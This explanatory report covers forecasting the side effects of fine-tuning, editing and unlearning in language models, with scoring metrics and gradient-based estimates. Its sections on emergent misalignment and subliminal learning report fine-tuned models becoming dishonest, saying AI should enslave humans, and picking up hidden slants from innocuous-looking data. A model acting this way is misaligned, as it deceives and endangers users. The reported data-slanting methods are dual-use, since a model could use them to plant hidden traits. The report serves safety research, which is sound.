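# Forecasting the side effects of fine-tuning, editing and unlearning in language models

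## What an intervention changes besides its target

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers usually change a model after its first training, for example by training it further to write better code, correcting an outdated fact, or trying to remove material it should not reproduce. An *intervention* is any deliberate change of this kind to a trained model. The *base model* is the model before the intervention, whether or not it has already had chat training.

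Interventions tend to change behaviors that the developer did not mean to touch. Such a change is a *collateral effect*, or side effect. Some side effects are as small as a shift in tone, but others are serious. After deploying Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic found that a training dataset on business skills had made the model more dishonest (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, 2026). Forecasting side effects means estimating such changes before making the intervention, or from a small trial of it.

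### Weights, loss, gradients and representations

What a network does with a prompt depends on its *weights*, the numbers by which it multiplies and sums its inputs on the way to a prediction. A large model has billions of them. Training adjusts the weights by means of a *loss*, a single number that is high when the model gives low probability to the wanted text. For a prompt $x$ and a wanted answer made of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the usual loss is

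$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights together. A model that gave every token of the answer a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

The *gradient* of the loss, written $\nabla L$, is a list with one entry per weight. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss on an example rises as that weight rises. In its simplest form, a training step moves every weight a little way against its entry,

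$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta),$$

with a small number $\eta$, the learning rate, setting the size of the step. A training run repeats this over many examples.

The network also computes intermediate results between the prompt and the prediction. Each layer produces a long vector of activations, called the *representation* of the input at that layer. Representations differ from prompt to prompt even though the weights stay the same. Inputs that the network processes in similar ways tend to have similar representations.

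### The kinds of intervention

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) is further training, with the loss above, on example prompts and answers. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) give a typical recipe in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*: one pass through the data, a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, and a loss computed only on the assistant's answers, so that the model isn't trained to reproduce the prompts.

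Full fine-tuning lets every weight move. *Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) is a cheaper variant that leaves the original weight matrices alone and trains a small correction to some of them. If $W$ is a matrix with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the corrected matrix is

$$W' = W + s\,BA,$$

where $B$ has only $r$ columns, $A$ has only $r$ rows, and $s$ is a fixed scaling factor. The number $r$ is the rank of the adapter. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 32, the two thin matrices hold about 262,000 trainable numbers, against 16.8 million in $W$ itself. This saves memory and computing time. It does not fence off the rest of the model's behavior, because the correction acts on every prompt that passes through the layer. Domingues and colleagues note that adapters of rank 1, the smallest possible, have been enough to produce the broad misbehavior described below.

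A *knowledge edit* aims to replace only one stored fact, such as the capital of a country. The developer computes a small weight change that makes the model give the new answer. Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), a widely used method, makes a rank-1 change to a single weight matrix.

*Unlearning*, by contrast, aims to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain data. Developers do this by altering the existing weights, often through more fine-tuning. The alternative is to remove the data from the training set and train again. Because the resulting model has never seen the data, it is the natural standard for judging unlearning, but repeating pretraining is usually too expensive. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) cites the same cost to explain why developers fine-tune existing models instead of training new ones. Removing data is practical for a smaller, later stage of training. Anthropic,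 for example, left out the business-skills component when it trained Claude Opus 4.8. Removal also has side effects, since the new model may lack other things it would have learned from the discarded data.

### Why the effects spread

A network uses the same weight matrices for different skills, such as writing recipes and writing proofs, so a training step that improves one skill can disturb another.

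A network with two weights shows how training on one example can change the output for another. Suppose the network outputs $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and earlier training set $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 0$, so that the input $(1, 0)$ gives the correct output of 1. The network is then trained to output 3 for the input $(1, 1)$. Because both inputs are 1, gradient descent raises both weights equally, until $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = 1$. The network now gives the correct output for the new example, but it outputs 2 instead of 1 for the old one. If the new input had been $(0, 1)$, only $w_2$ would have changed, and the output for $(1, 0)$ would still be 1.

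In a larger network, overlap in the internal representations matters as well as overlap in the raw inputs. The psychologist Robert French had argued since the early 1990s that forgetting was largely a consequence of such overlap. His review, French (1999), *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, traces the problem to the single set of shared weights that also lets a network generalize. This complicates attempts to engineer side effects away. A developer who fine-tunes a model on a few thousand polite answers wants the politeness to carry over to questions outside the training set, but the same shared weights can also spread unwanted changes.

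### Forgetting, emergent misalignment and subliminal learning

*Forgetting*, the loss of performance on old examples or tasks after training on new ones, is the oldest known side effect. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen named it "catastrophic interference" in 1989. They trained a small network on 17 addition facts involving the number one, from 1 + 1 up to 9 + 1 and 1 + 9, until it had learned them thoroughly. Then they trained it on 17 facts involving the number two. French reports that accuracy on the old facts fell from 100% to 20% within five trials of the new training, to 1% five trials later, and to zero by the fifteenth trial.

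This test was harsh because it used a tiny network and mixed no old examples in with the new ones. Language models usually lose less, but still a lot. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026) compared 19 fine-tuned models with their base models and found that scores on general skills had fallen by 33.2 percentage points on average. The eight models fine-tuned for mathematics rose from 11.3% to 56.0% on problems from the AIME 2024 competition but fell from 71.3% to 52.7% on a test of following instructions.

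One of the nutrition models in that study was a version of Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, that the researchers fine-tuned to estimate the nutrients in a described meal. It recognized 99.6% of non-food queries as unrelated to food before fine-tuning, but only 10.7% afterwards. A model trained this way responds to "Hello, world!" with a figure for carbohydrates. The drop in score does not show whether the model has lost knowledge or still represents greetings and meals quite differently but applies the new answer format to both.

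*Emergent misalignment* is broad harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data. Jan Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025 after fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks whose answers contained security vulnerabilities. According to the publisher's notice of the work, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. When asked for philosophical thoughts, the fine-tuned model suggested that artificial intelligence should enslave humans.

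The 20% rate was measured on that set of questions. Domingues and colleagues warn that such rates depend on the questions, the judge model, and the thresholds for counting an answer as misaligned, so the difference from zero is more reliable than the exact figure.

For a forecaster, the controls in Betley's study matter as much as the main result. According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), neither secure code nor insecure code that the prompts framed as educational produced the effect. The vulnerabilities alone therefore cannot explain the change. The apparent purpose of the answer also matters, so two datasets containing much the same code can have very different effects. Domingues and colleagues tested eight models using twelve harmful datasets, each paired with harmless answers to the same prompts, and found almost no misalignment from the harmless versions. But Zhang,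 Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, trained models on human answers to chemistry questions from an online forum and saw broad misalignment even from the most upvoted answers, though the most downvoted answers caused more. Good answers in the training data are therefore some reassurance, but they don't rule out misalignment.

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described *subliminal learning*, in which a "student" model acquires a trait of a "teacher" model by training on data that the teacher wrote and that never mentions the trait. A careful reader can see that something is wrong with insecure code, but would not see the trait in this data. In the best-known version, the data are number sequences and the trait is a liking for a certain animal. Ye and colleagues count 22 datasets with such effects in Cloud and colleagues' work, made of number sequences,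 code and written-out reasoning. Some passed on a preference for an animal or a tree, and others passed on misalignment.

In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) built datasets to favor a chosen person, animal or place, then had people and language models screen out anything visibly connected to it. Qwen3-14B named Ronald Reagan as its favorite leader in 9.4% of answers before training, and in 98.4% after training on 8,747 examples that appeared to have nothing to do with him. A dataset meant to favor pandas had a milder effect, raising the rate from 13.4% to 30.0%. The dataset meant to favor New York City lowered the share of answers naming it as a favorite place from 75.8% to 3.4%, and ordinary data with no hidden slant lowered it to 0.8%. A forecast based on which city the data favored would have gotten the direction of the change wrong.

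### Finding out before training or afterwards

In all of these experiments, the researchers measured the effect by training a model and then questioning it. This kind of detection can be systematic. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, give the same prompts to a base model and its altered version. One language model proposes a description of how the answers differ, and another uses that description to try to identify which model wrote each of a set of new, unlabeled answers. Descriptions that do not help with this fail the test.

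One test of the method used a Llama 3 model in which ten facts had been edited with ROME. On average, 41 of 135 descriptions based on prompts about personality and values passed. The edited model digressed into the politics of Belarus, Albania and the Soviet Union, which fits the content of the edits (one concerned Tirana, the Albanian capital). It was also more likely to justify harm or deception. A conventional benchmark that measures only the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" had shown almost no change.

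A Llama 2 model from which other researchers had tried to delete the Harry Potter books did better, with none of the 135 personality descriptions passing. But on prompts asking the model to complete sentences about people and other entities, an average of 10 out of 50 descriptions passed, because the altered model more often left blanks or got facts wrong. A third model, trained on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, changed the most, with 108 of 135 descriptions passing. It reasoned step by step and also rejected harmful requests more consistently, a side effect most developers would accept.

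Detection comes only after the developer has paid for the training, and it can find only the side effects that the chosen prompts bring out. *CapTrack* (2026), a survey and test suite for forgetting, observes that most earlier studies tested a small fraction of the capabilities that matter in use. Ye and colleagues add that a developer may not know to test for a side effect until it has done harm.

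A forecast has to be made before training. Wang and colleagues define the task as a function that takes a training set and a model not yet trained on it, and estimates how often some unwanted behavior would appear after training. French records in *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks* that a workshop in the early 1990s already had on its agenda how far catastrophic forgetting can be predicted.

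A forecaster has several kinds of evidence before training starts. A person or a language model can read the training data. The forecaster can use the base model to compute a loss, a gradient and representations for each proposed training example and for examples of any behavior the developer wants to protect. Theories of interference relate such quantities to the damage one task does to another. Records of earlier fine-tuning runs show which tasks harmed which skills, and the pattern may extend to an untried task. For an edit, the developer can often compute the exact weight change and inspect it before adopting it.

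Zhang and colleagues study the data, the state of the model before training, and the course of the training loss. A developer can observe the loss only once training has begun, but can estimate its course early by running a small trial with a few hundred steps, a sample of the data, or a smaller model. The trial requires some training, and its result is useful only if it carries over to the full run.

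## Stating a forecast that can be scored

A warning that a fine-tune "might affect honesty" is too vague to score, because almost any result would fit it. The forecaster first has to specify the base model, the training data, the learning rate, the batch size, the number of steps, and whether training will update all the weights or only an adapter.

The list of behaviors and the questions that will measure them should also be set before training. The 20% rate of misaligned answers in Betley's GPT-4o experiment came from eight questions that the researchers had picked afterwards for their interesting answers. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6% on 48 questions registered in advance. A forecast of 6% would therefore have been right or badly wrong depending on which set of questions was used to score it.

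A forecast also needs a minimum size of change that counts, say five percentage points, because with enough test questions even a trivial shift becomes statistically significant. If a judge model grades the answers, the cut-off for a bad answer matters too. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), moving that cut-off from 50 to 90 altered the misalignment rates, but the pattern of change from before to after fine-tuning held for all four models and three tasks. This is a reason to forecast the change in a rate rather than the rate itself.

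Almost any fine-tuning changes a model a little. A developer can measure how much by training a control, which is the same model fine-tuned with the same recipe on harmless data. Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o on insecure code and used a version trained on secure code as the control. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, the original model scored 75.5%, the insecure-code model 63.5% and the control 83.0%. The insecure-code model therefore scored 12 points below the original model and 19.5 below the control. A developer who wants to know whether the new model will be worse than the present one needs the comparison with the original, while the comparison with the control is for studying what the vulnerabilities themselves did. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, use both comparisons, counting a failure only if its rate rises significantly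 above the base model's and by more than harmless fine-tuning would raise it.

### Scoring yes-or-no forecasts

Suppose the list has 1,000 behaviors and the fine-tune disturbs 220 of them. The base rate is then 22%, about the same as in Chen and colleagues' test set. Someone who answers "no" every time is right in 780 cases, for an accuracy of 78%, but identifies none of the side effects.

The *Brier score* is the average squared distance between forecast and outcome,

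$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the forecast probability for behavior $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the fine-tune disturbed it and 0 if not. Lower is better. "No" every time means $p_i = 0$, which costs 1 for each of the 220 disturbed behaviors and nothing for the rest, so the score is 0.22. A constant forecast of 0.22 does better:

$$\frac{220 \times 0.78^2 + 780 \times 0.22^2}{1000} \approx 0.17.$$

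A forecaster who always gives the base rate $b$ scores $b(1-b)$, so a useful forecaster must beat 0.17 here. Beating 0.22, or the 0.25 that comes from always answering "50%", shows very little.

A forecaster with some real information gives 300 behaviors a probability of 0.6 and the other 700 a probability of 0.1. The fine-tune disturbs 150 of the 300 and 70 of the 700, so her Brier score is 0.141. If she has to answer "yes" for the 300 and "no" for the 700 instead, she is right 150 + 630 = 780 times, which is again 78% accuracy.

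*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only how well forecasts rank behaviors. It is the chance that a randomly chosen disturbed behavior has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen undisturbed one, with ties counting half. There are 220 × 780 = 171,600 such pairs. Her forecasts put 94,500 of them in the right order and tie on 66,600, so her AUROC is (94,500 + 33,300) / 171,600 = 0.74, compared with 0.5 for any constant forecast.

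*F1* applies to plain yes-or-no answers and ignores the behaviors that the forecaster correctly left alone. It combines precision (the share of flagged behaviors that the fine-tune did disturb) with recall (the share of disturbed behaviors that the forecaster flagged):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

Her precision is 150/300, or 50%, and her recall is 150/220, or 68%, so her F1 is 0.58. The baseline of flagging all 1,000 behaviors would score 0.36.

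*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A common measure is the expected calibration error, the average gap between the mean forecast and the observed rate across groups of similar forecasts, weighted by group size. Suppose a forecaster gives 30% of behaviors a 60% chance of being disturbed by a fine-tune, and the other 70% a 10% chance. If the fine-tune disturbs 50% of the first group and 10% of the second, her expected calibration error is 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.03.

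| Forecaster | Accuracy | Brier | AUROC | F1 | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 78% | 0.220 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Always 0.22 | 78% | 0.172 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 for 300 behaviors, 0.1 for 700 | 78% | 0.141 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.03 |

The constant forecast of 0.22 is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding what to test. Forecasts with a high AUROC can still be badly calibrated, since halving every probability would make them far too low without changing the AUROC.

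Some methods predict how large each change will be, or only an order of risk. For these the usual measure is Spearman's *rank correlation*, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. Without ties it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between an item's predicted and actual rank. Suppose a forecaster predicts drops of 8, 5, 2 and 1 points on four skills, and the actual drops are 20, 3, 6 and 1. The middle two have changed places, so $\rho = 1 - 12/60 = 0.8$. That looks good, although the worst drop was two and a half times the predicted size.

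### Two runs on the same data

A forecast usually can't score perfectly, because the outcome depends partly on chance. Each training run has a *seed*, a number that fixes its random choices. According to *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), the seed affects a fine-tuned model by setting the order of the training batches and the starting values of the parameters. The paper adds that researchers rarely compare several seeds because fine-tuning large models is so expensive.

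Differences between seeds can be large enough to spoil a forecast. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Llama-1B models fine-tuned on the same instruction data with the same settings had harmfulness scores from 0.73 to 0.82 across five seeds. Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful every time, so the direction was predictable even though the exact score was not. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) uses reruns of one recipe as a control condition to show how much results vary when only the seed changes. In that paper, the variance between training runs was roughly twice the sampling variance used to calculate the usual error bars.

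If a recipe disturbs some behavior in six runs out of ten, the best forecast for a single run is 0.6. Its squared error is 0.16 if the disturbance occurs and 0.36 if it doesn't, or 0.24 on average. A confident "yes" would average 0.40. No forecast can average below 0.24 without information about how the particular run will go. The sensible target is therefore the distribution over runs, stated as either the share of runs in which the behavior changes by more than the agreed amount or the average change and its spread.

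### Attribution over a distribution of runs

The same problem arises in data attribution, which scores training examples by their effect on a behavior. The usual definition compares two trained models. If $m$ is some measurement, such as the loss on a test question, and $\theta(D)$ is the model trained on dataset $D$, then the influence of an example $z$ is

$$m(\theta(D)) - m(\theta(D \setminus z)),$$

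where $D \setminus z$ is the dataset without $z$. This assumes that training on $D$ always gives the same model. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, drop the assumption. They treat each run as a random draw and define influence as the difference between two distributions of $m$, one for runs with the example and one for runs without it.

One can measure that difference by comparing the means or the variances, or by using the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The choice of measure can change the answer. In a small regression problem, removing one data point moved the average prediction most, while removing its neighbor moved the average only modestly but made the predictions far more scattered. By Wasserstein distance, the neighbor was the most influential point.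 A developer might care about this kind of effect, where a dataset leaves average honesty unchanged but makes an occasional run much worse.

Retraining many times without each example would take too much compute, so Mlodozeniec and colleagues estimate the second distribution from the first. They train several models on the full dataset. For each model, they differentiate through the training steps to compute how its final weights would have shifted had the example counted less in training, then apply that shift. The shifted models serve as approximate draws from training without the example. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, this shift approaches the one given by influence functions as training goes on. Influence functions estimate the shift from gradients and curvature, which takes less compute.

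Fixing the seed is a poor way to avoid these problems, because removing even one example can change which batch every later example falls into, and a small early difference can lead to quite different final weights. In a test on CIFAR-10, a set of small labeled photographs, the researchers removed the 5,000 training images whose removal was predicted to improve the model most. Accuracy rose more, on average, when they chose the images by their average predicted effect over ten seeds than when they chose them separately for each seed.

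The approach also explains why earlier studies found almost no correlation between the predicted and actual effects of removing a single example. Mlodozeniec and colleagues got the same result for individual runs, but found a clear correlation when they averaged over many seeds. One example's effect can be smaller than the variation between runs. If removing an example changes a score by 1 point and runs vary with a standard deviation of 3, a developer needs 72 runs with the example and 72 without it to bring the standard error of the difference down to half a point. For the same reason, the linear datamodeling score, a common test of attribution methods, removes random groups of examples and takes the rank correlation between predicted and actual average effects.

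These experiments used regression networks and image models, so they do not show how many seeds a forecast about a language model would need.

### How much a short trial can reveal

Some of the uncertainty goes away once training begins. Luo, Wang and Tang (2026), in *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction*, separate what a trial run can teach from what it cannot. Let $R$ be the final score and $I_c$ everything the forecaster knows after watching $c$ training steps. The expected squared error of the best possible forecast is

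$$\mathcal{L}(c) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Var}(R \mid I_\infty)]}_{\text{intrinsic limit}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Var}(R \mid I_c) - \operatorname{Var}(R \mid I_\infty)]}_{\text{optimization variance}}.$$

The intrinsic limit is the uncertainty that would remain after watching the whole run. Luo and colleagues attribute it to sources such as noisy labels and a poor match between model and data. The optimization variance is the uncertainty that watching longer could still remove. They show that in a stable stretch of training it shrinks no faster than $Kc^{-\alpha}$, where $K$ and $\alpha$ depend on the task and the optimizer. If it shrinks at exactly that rate, halving this variance takes a trial twice as long when $\alpha$ is 1 and sixteen times as long when $\alpha$ is 0.25.

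To see how real tasks behave, they fine-tuned Qwen, Llama and Mistral models of up to 8 billion parameters with LoRA, repeating each task 1,500 times at each trial length. The tasks fell into three groups:

- In sentiment classification the outcome was clear almost at once, and facts known before training were nearly enough to predict it.
- Arithmetic word problems had long plateaus, so a short trial gave unstable predictions and a longer one was worth its cost.
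- Where labels were noisy or the task ambiguous, the results stayed scattered however long the trial.

A trial of 25 steps put 69% of tasks in the same group as the full analysis did. A trial of 100 steps matched on 90%, and one of 200 steps did no better but took 1.7 times as much compute. Predicting a task's group is much easier than predicting its score. That score measures performance on the task being trained, and Luo and colleagues did not test whether side effects can be grouped in the same way.

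Their formula also assumes that the trial is the first part of the run the developer wants to forecast. A separate trial with a different seed can show the data's usual effect on the model, but not how the final run will differ from it by chance.

### When emergent misalignment appears

Schreiber and Goldstein's study shows how much the seed and the length of training can matter. They fine-tuned 12 open models, with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code and separately on secure code. They used two seeds, and each run made one pass through 5,400 examples, which took about 40 steps. The fine-tuned models completed each of 240 neutral sentence openings three times, with openings such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. Schreiber and Goldstein counted a run as misaligned if the insecure-code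 model scored significantly below the secure-code one.

Only two of the 12 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, were misaligned with both seeds. Three more were misaligned with only one seed. Six showed no effect, and the last had results for only one seed, with no significant gap. In the table, an asterisk marks a significant gap, and the last column gives the latest checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from partway through training) at which the gap was not yet significant.

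| Model | Gap, seed 100 | Gap, seed 200 | Last checkpoint without a significant gap, and share of the coding task learned by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06* | 4.42* | Step 8 (93.3%); step 8 (100%) |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02* | 1.21* | Step 24 (96.6%); step 12 (75.1%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 2.06* | Seed 200: step 28 (87.2%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 | 2.29* | Seed 200: step 36 (98.5%) |
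| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 | 1.00* | Seed 200: step 32 (100%) |

The results for the three inconsistent models are less contradictory than the yes-or-no labels suggest. All three models had a gap in the same direction with both seeds, and Llama-3.1-70B narrowly missed significance with one seed (p = 0.051). A forecast of the average gap would have worked better for these models than a forecast of the label.

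Consistent misalignment appeared only in models above 200 billion parameters, and size correlated with the gap at 0.67. This evidence comes from 13 models, including GPT-4o, and depends mostly on the few largest. The threshold did not hold when Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice instead, since all 12 became misaligned. The correlation with size was stronger on that data, at 0.90.

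In the code experiments, the models had usually learned most of the task before they became misaligned. On average they had learned 93% of it at the last checkpoint without a significant gap. That checkpoint could still come early in training, as it did for DeepSeek-V3.1, which passed it a fifth of the way through. In five of the seven misaligned runs, stopping in time would have kept at least 90% of the new skill. These "safe" checkpoints are somewhat generous, since a gap can be real without being significant, and Schreiber and Goldstein took the latest checkpoint that passed.

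Other effects began at different points in training. With the medical data, misalignment began, on average, after 38.6% of the improvement in training loss. In every model, stopping early enough to prevent it would have kept less than 90% of that improvement. Truthfulness fell significantly in 13 of the code runs. Stopping early would have prevented this in 11 of them, but in the other two the decline began when the models had learned 6% of the task or none of it.

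Stopping early also did not always remove the problem. When system prompts encouraged bad behavior, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43–48% of the time, close to the fully trained version's 52–53% and well above the secure-code model's 21–27%. Under an "evil" prompt, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, much closer to its control's 36% than to the fully trained model's 74%.

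The learning rate matters as well as the number of steps. OpenAI's fine-tuning service does not provide intermediate checkpoints, so Schreiber and Goldstein cut the learning rate for GPT-4o to 3% of the default. The gap between the insecure-code model and its control fell from 2.38 points to 0.56, and the model kept 97.7% of its performance on the coding task.

A forecast therefore has to include the stopping point. Training on insecure code had not detectably misaligned DeepSeek-V3.1 at step 8, but it had at step 40. For Qwen3-235B, one of two runs showed a significant gap at step 24. A forecaster with only those two runs to go on should put the chance of a significant gap near 50% at step 24, lower at step 8 and much higher at the end of training. If the developer plans to release whichever checkpoint does best on some test, the forecast should be for that checkpoint.

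## Computing side effects from gradients

Training changes a model's behavior by moving its weights. A developer can use gradients to work out where a fine-tune will move the weights and how a behavior responds to that movement, and so estimate the side effect without running the fine-tune.

### The effect of one training step

One training step on an example $z$ changes the weights by $-\eta\,\nabla L(z)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Now take another example $q$, which the developer is not training on. Over a short distance its loss changes almost along a straight line, and its own gradient gives the slope for each weight. Multiplying each weight's movement by its slope and adding up the results gives the *first-order estimate*:

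$$L(q, \theta_{\text{new}}) - L(q, \theta) \approx -\eta\,\nabla L(q)\cdot\nabla L(z).$$

The dot stands for the dot product, the sum of the products of matching entries. Training on $z$ lowers the loss on $q$ if the dot product is positive and raises it if the dot product is negative.

Suppose a model has two weights, the gradient on $z$ is $(2, 1)$ and the learning rate is 0.1. Three bystanders, examples outside the training data, have gradients $(1, -1)$, $(-1, 1)$ and $(1, -2)$. Their dot products with $(2, 1)$ are 1, −1 and 0, so the estimated loss falls by 0.1 on the first bystander, rises by 0.1 on the second and does not change on the third. The estimate is linear, so its error comes from the curvature of the loss. This error shrinks with the square of the step size, so halving the learning rate cuts it to about a quarter.

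The first-order estimate can be badly wrong for something the model already does perfectly. The two-weight network from the start of this report gave the correct output of 1 for the input $(1, 0)$ until training on another example pushed the output to 2. Before that training, the error on $(1, 0)$ was zero, so the gradient of a squared-error loss was zero, and so was the estimate of the damage. Estimating the change in the output instead of the loss solves the problem here, because the output for $(1, 0)$ has gradient $(1, 0)$ with respect to the weights, and any step that raises the first weight raises that output by the same amount.

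Language models have the same blind spot. If a model gives the right token probability $p$, the usual loss is $-\log p$. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, compare it with the negative log-odds, $-\log[p/(1-p)]$, and show that

$$\nabla(-\log p) = (1-p)\,\nabla\!\left(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right).$$

At $p = 0.99$, the gradient of the usual loss is a hundredth of the log-odds gradient. Suppose a fine-tune lowers the log-odds by 4.6, which takes $p$ from 0.99 to 0.5. The loss rises by 0.68, but a linear forecast from the starting gradient gives a rise of only 0.046. A developer who wants to protect answers the model already gives confidently does better to forecast the log-odds and convert the result to a probability.

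The dot product is the same in either order, so the estimate implies that training on $z$ helps $q$ as much as training on $q$ helps $z$. Matelsky, Ungar and Kording (2024), in *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning*, fine-tuned models on single examples and measured the loss on others. The effects were roughly symmetric in a small image network but generally asymmetric in Phi-3, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters. The simple estimate therefore missed part of the effect in Phi-3, even with a single training example.

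### Adding up a whole run

A fine-tune usually has hundreds or thousands of steps. TracIn, a method that Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, adds up the first-order estimates for every step that used a given example:

$$\text{TracIn}(z, q) = \sum_{t\,:\,z \in B_t} \frac{\eta_t}{b}\,\nabla L(q, \theta_t)\cdot\nabla L(z, \theta_t).$$

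Here $B_t$ is the batch of examples at step $t$, $b$ is the batch size, and $\theta_t$ denotes the weights at that step. A positive score means $z$ lowered the loss on $q$.

The approximation can be very good for single steps. In a digit-recognition network with 240,000 weights, Garima and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between the estimated and actual changes in loss at each step. The full sum requires the weights from every step, so in practice they use a handful of saved checkpoints. This saves a lot of work, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that it may make the estimates less accurate. The choice of checkpoint also matters. In the digit network, one checkpoint from the middle of training matched the full sum better than the last one did, because by the end the loss had flattened out and the gradients were small.

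A forecaster has no checkpoints from the planned run. But the formula also works for an example that was never in the training set, as Garima and colleagues point out. The score then estimates what the example would have done had training visited it at each checkpoint. The simplest forecast uses the base model as the only checkpoint. For one pass through $N$ proposed examples, it gives

$$\Delta L(q) \approx -\frac{\eta}{b}\,\nabla L(q)\cdot\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla L(z_i).$$

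With 6,000 examples, batches of 32, a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and an average dot product of −40, the predicted rise in loss is 0.075. The developer can compute this total from just the sum of the training gradients. Computing each dot product separately takes more computation but shows which examples to leave out. Checkpoints from a short trial run can replace the base model for the later part of the sum.

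### Estimating what happens without an example

When the planned change is to remove training data, an *influence function* can estimate the result without retraining the model. Statisticians developed the technique in the 1970s, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought it to deep learning.

Suppose training has found the weights $\theta^*$ that minimize the average loss $J(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i L(z_i, \theta)$ over $n$ examples. At a minimum the gradient $\nabla J(\theta^*)$ is zero. Now give one example $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$, so that training minimizes $J(\theta) + \epsilon L(z, \theta)$. The minimum moves to $\theta^* + \Delta$, where the gradient is again zero:

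$$\nabla J(\theta^* + \Delta) + \epsilon\,\nabla L(z, \theta^* + \Delta) = 0.$$

For a small $\Delta$, the first term is about $H\Delta$. The matrix $H$, called the Hessian, holds the curvature of the average loss: how fast each entry of the gradient changes as each weight changes. The second term is about $\epsilon\,\nabla L(z, \theta^*)$, if we ignore a correction proportional to $\epsilon\Delta$, the product of two small quantities. Solving for $\Delta$ gives

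$$\Delta \approx -\epsilon\,H^{-1}\nabla L(z, \theta^*).$$

Each example has weight $1/n$ in the average, so removing $z$ means setting $\epsilon = -1/n$:

$$\Delta \approx \frac{1}{n}\,H^{-1}\nabla L(z, \theta^*).$$

The effect on any measurement $m$, such as the loss on a test question, is then about $\nabla m\cdot\Delta$. Adding an example instead of removing one reverses the sign.

### Why the formula gives 3.67 instead of 3

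Suppose a model has a single weight $\theta$ and is trained on the numbers 2, 4 and 9 with the loss $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - x)^2$. The best value of $\theta$ is the mean, 5. The gradient of the loss on 9 is $5 - 9 = -4$, and the curvature is 1. By the formula, removing 9 changes $\theta$ by $\frac{1}{3}\times(-4) \approx -1.33$, from 5 to 3.67. Retraining on 2 and 4 would give their mean, 3.

The error comes from the small correction dropped in the derivation. Each of the three points contributes a third of the curvature, so removing 9 lowers the curvature from 1 to 2/3, but the formula still divides by 1. Dividing −1.33 by 2/3 gives a change of −2, which brings the estimate to exactly 3. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) describes this error in linear regression, where the formula ignores an example's leverage, a measure of how strongly the example can pull the fit toward itself.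 The formula therefore underestimates the effect of removing outliers the most, and removing the example with the highest score may not have the largest effect.

For a mean, the formula's error is negligible when the developer removes one example out of 5,000, but when they remove half the data, the true change is twice the estimate. When the developer adds data, the formula overestimates the change instead. For example, adding a second 9 to three numbers with a mean of 5 raises the mean to 6, while the formula gives 6.33. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) offers a quick correction for models with many parameters, where ordinary influence functions are comparatively inaccurate.

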